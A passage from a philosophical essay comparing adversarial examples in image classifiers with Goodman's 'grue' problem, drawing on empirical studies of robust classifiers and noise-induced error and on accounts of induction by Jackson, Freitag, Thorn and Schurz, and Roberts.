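Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, measured what such a search can find when the learned judges are image classifiers. They used a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a fairly realistic picture, and ran an evolutionary search over those numbers. In each of up to 500 rounds, the search produced 22 pictures and moved towards the ones the judges scored better. It never used the judges' parameters or gradients.

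The judges were adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, used in pairs. A picture scored highly if one judge confidently classified it as, say, a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for the 1,008 resulting pictures, with no time limit. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. Each judge predicted it between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is about chance.

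That last result is less striking than it looks because the two judges always gave opposite answers. Exactly one of them agreed with each human choice, so their average had to be 50%. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in the search. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, whereas people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robust classifiers therefore depart from human categories in some of the same ways, and a search aimed at particular judges can find further faults specific to those judges.

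An ordinary reward model does not reward disagreement between two judges, so the experiment shows what a search can find but doesn't measure how often training will find it. A search against a single judge can also go wrong. When Salvatore and colleagues started from noise and changed it to raise a network's confidence in a class, the results were unrecognisable for all ten classes, even with a network that scored 43.21% under attack.

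### Ordinary error in many dimensions

Perhaps a network can have adversarial examples without having learned a deviant concept. Memorising wrong labels can produce them, as Nakkiran showed in an experiment with squares, and a more general argument assumes only that the network sometimes misclassifies noisy pictures.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, make this argument. Suppose that someone adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each of the n numbers in a picture, and that a network gets a share μ of the noisy versions wrong. Suppose also that the boundary between its right and wrong answers is flat and lies at a distance d from the original picture. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can change the answer. That part is a single normal variable with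 standard deviation σ, and the network errs when it exceeds d. Therefore

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 2.33 standard deviations away. The noise in the other n − 1 directions doesn't affect the answer, but it makes up nearly all of the noise's length, which is typically σ√n. With σ = 0.1, the formula gives these distances:

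| Numbers in the picture | Nearest error | Typical length of the noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 0.23 | 5.54 |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 0.23 | 38.8 |

A CIFAR-10 network that classifies 99% of these noisy pictures correctly would therefore misclassify some picture 24 times closer to the original than a typical noisy picture is.

The formula assumes flat boundaries, which real networks don't have, so Ford and colleagues tested it. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network made errors 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to the formula's predictions. An adversarially trained network differed most, with errors further away than predicted. In one example, noise with σ = 0.08 made an ImageNet network label a picture of a panda "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts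 that the nearest error of that kind is at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189.

For a given error rate in noise, a flat boundary also keeps errors as far as possible from a typical noisy picture. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that, whatever shape the region of errors has, at least half of the noisy pictures lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and μ is the fraction of noisy pictures the network gets wrong. A network can therefore keep errors far away only by making almost none in noise. To keep the nearest error 0.5 away when σ is 0.1, a network with a flat boundary could get only about one noisy picture in 3.5 million wrong.

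Small adversarial perturbations are therefore poor evidence that a network has learned a strange concept, since ordinary error in a space of many dimensions predicts them. But the formula gives only a distance, and doesn't explain why separately trained networks make the same mistake, or how a new network trained on perturbed photographs with the wrong labels can learn to recognise ordinary ones.

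The geometry is also compatible with a foreign predicate. All the errors beyond a flat boundary lie in one direction, and that direction may carry information. In the earlier example with 10,000 faint pixels, the classifier's boundary is exactly flat, and the direction across it predicts the labels of natural pictures very well.

Errors on natural pictures would not be enough for this argument. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) studied a visual task with a known true boundary between the classes, and approximated training on unlimited data. The remaining errors on test pictures tended to lie near the true boundary, where people also find the task harder. But adversarial examples turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Training with random noise removed most of them, and the rest tended to lie near the true boundary. This fits Ford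 and colleagues' account, which traces adversarial examples to errors on noisy pictures.

### The missing translation

Goodman's answer to Carnap relied on a translation that works in both directions. Once we know whether anyone examined a stone before t, we can work out from its colour whether it is grue or bleen, and vice versa.

Nobody knows of a similar translation for a real network's classes. Even if we know that a picture shows a panda and that someone has perturbed it, we can't work out which label the network will give it. One network labelled a panda "miniature poodle" after one perturbation and "indri", a kind of lemur, after another. We also can't work out what a perturbed picture shows from its label, since one labelled "gibbon" could show almost anything.

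Invented rules such as "cat XOR faint pattern" do have a translation, and an attacker can create such a translation for a real network. In the wrong-label experiment, the researchers perturbed every picture of a cat towards "deer" and every picture of a dog towards "frog". Someone who knew this scheme could recover the true class of nearly all those pictures from the network's labels. But the researchers chose the scheme and could have paired the classes differently.

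The human "gibbon" can always be defined in terms of the network's. Let D be the set of pictures on which the two disagree. Then a picture shows a gibbon if the network labels it "gibbon" or it belongs to D, but not both. This works for any two classes, however unrelated, so it establishes nothing about these two. The only known way to find out whether a picture belongs to D is to compare the human label with the network's. "Examined before t" connects green and grue in the same way, but people can find out whether they have examined a stone without first settling its colour.

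Goodman's symmetry argument does not apply without an independent description of D. A network's class might be formally on a par with ours, as grue is with green, but someone would first have to find a way to translate between the two.

### Blaming the sample

Some philosophers think the problem with "grue" lies in how it relates to the sample. Frank Jackson's 1975 condition rules out the grue hypothesis because the examined emeralds would not have been grue if nobody had examined them before t. The same condition, with "unperturbed" in place of "examined", also rules out projecting the faint pattern D from natural dog photographs to perturbed ones.

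But Jackson's condition applies to each inference separately. For the inference from the training photographs to new natural ones, the relevant property is "used in training", and the training photographs would have contained pattern D even if no engineer had used them. The condition therefore permits projecting the pattern to new natural photographs, even though it forbids projecting it to perturbed pictures.

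Freitag, in *The Disjunctive Riddle and the Grue-Paradox*, thinks that Jackson chose the wrong kind of dependence. Suppose we draw 99 of the 100 balls in an urn, find that they are all plastic, and know that the last ball is wooden. The 99 balls are also all "plastic or radioactive". If we could project that predicate to the last ball, we could conclude that it is radioactive, since it isn't plastic, which is absurd. Freitag's explanation is that we believe the 99 balls are plastic or radioactive only because we believe they are plastic, and we already know that the last ball isn't plastic.

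Freitag explains grue in the same way. We believe the stones are grue only because we believe they are green and in the sample, and we know the remaining stones aren't in it. Our belief that the stones are green comes from looking at them, and we would still hold it if we forgot about the sample. Freitag's condition concerns dependence between beliefs, whereas Jackson's concerns dependence between facts.

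Jackson's and Freitag's proposals differ when nobody has looked at the colour of the sampled balls. We then know only that the balls are in the sample, so they are all "sampled or green". For all we know they are green, in which case the predicate would have applied to them even if they had not been sampled. Jackson's condition therefore does not block the projection, but Freitag's does.

Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, reply with the case of Tamara, whose only colour sensor detects whether things are grue. She doesn't know the date, so she can tell that her emeralds are grue but not whether they are green. When she learns that t has only just arrived, she infers that she examined the emeralds before t and that they are therefore green. Her belief that they are green now depends on when she examined them, but her belief that they are grue doesn't,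 so by Freitag's rule she should project grue. Thorn and Schurz think, plausibly, that she should project green.

Like Tamara's sensor, a classifier responds to pattern D directly, without first establishing that the picture is unperturbed. Freitag's explanation of what is wrong with grue therefore doesn't apply to the patterns that networks use.

Thorn and Schurz ask instead when projection is reliable. They describe two ideal conditions. The first is random sampling, in which every group of a given size has the same chance of being the sample. The second is a stable domain, in which things have the same intrinsic properties no matter which of them are sampled. Under these conditions, a large sample will usually resemble the whole.

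Suppose that "examined before t" means being in the sample, and that 95% of all emeralds are green and the rest are blue. About 95% of the sample will be green, and so will about 95% of the remaining emeralds. An emerald in the sample is grue if it is green, so about 95% of the sample is grue. But an emerald outside the sample is grue only if it is blue, so only about 5% of the remainder is grue. In general, if the share of green emeralds is p, projecting grue from the sample predicts that about p of the remainder is grue, when the true share is about 1 − p. The prediction is accurate only when about half the emeralds are green.

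Under this approach, Thorn and Schurz allow people to project highly gerrymandered properties, although they add that natural ones are more reliable when the sample is small.

By their standard, being unperturbed differs from being examined. Perturbing a picture changes its pixels, whereas examining an emerald leaves the stone as it was and matters only because of how "grue" is defined. Whether a picture contains pattern D, or whether GoogLeNet with its present parameters labels it "gibbon", depends on its pixels and not on which pictures anyone happened to sample. These predicates are therefore acceptable for projection.

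The other condition, random sampling, fails because the training photographs came from a natural source, and a perturbed picture had no chance of being among them. The photographs alone therefore do not justify projecting even "has a cat's shape" to perturbed pictures. People can project it because they know from elsewhere that such small changes do not turn cats into dogs.

Roberts (2014), in *Again With the Grue!*, also looks for a solution that doesn't treat "grue" as a bad predicate. He starts from the statistical syllogism: if most Fs are G and x is an F, then x is probably G, unless we know something that makes x less likely to be G than other Fs are. For example, if most pictures that a network labels "gibbon" show gibbons, a user can normally trust the label, but not after learning that someone perturbed the picture to get that label.

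A stricter view requires the user to know that a random process selected the picture. Roberts rejects this because it would rule out too many sensible everyday inferences. The stricter view is more attractive when an attacker may have chosen the picture, because an attacker picks pictures for which the inference fails and has good reason to hide having done so.

### Which analogy the differences defeat

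The strongest objections to comparing a network's whole rule with grue are the missing translation and the sampling accounts. They defeat any claim that the two have the same defect. A real network's classes are not known to be a simple rearrangement of ours, and its rule is untested on perturbed pictures because the sample left them out, not because its predicates refer to the sample. The possibility of refutation counts against the analogy only once people label perturbed pictures, because at the end of training the labels still fit rules that disagree about those pictures. The need to search for adversarial examples does not count against it, since a deviant rule can have rare exceptions.

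The foreign-predicate analogy survives nearly all of these objections. It does not require the network to be right about the altered panda, so showing that this label is wrong does not affect it. It also does not require us to translate the network's categories into ours, since we could not define the colour categories of animals with four kinds of colour-detecting cell in terms of our own. Jackson's condition and the sampling account both allow a fragile pattern to be projected to new natural pictures from the same source. Ordinary error is the most serious threat, because it can produce adversarial examples without any useful feature. It defeats the analogy for perturbations from which other networks learn nothing, but not for those from which a new network learns to classify ordinary photographs.
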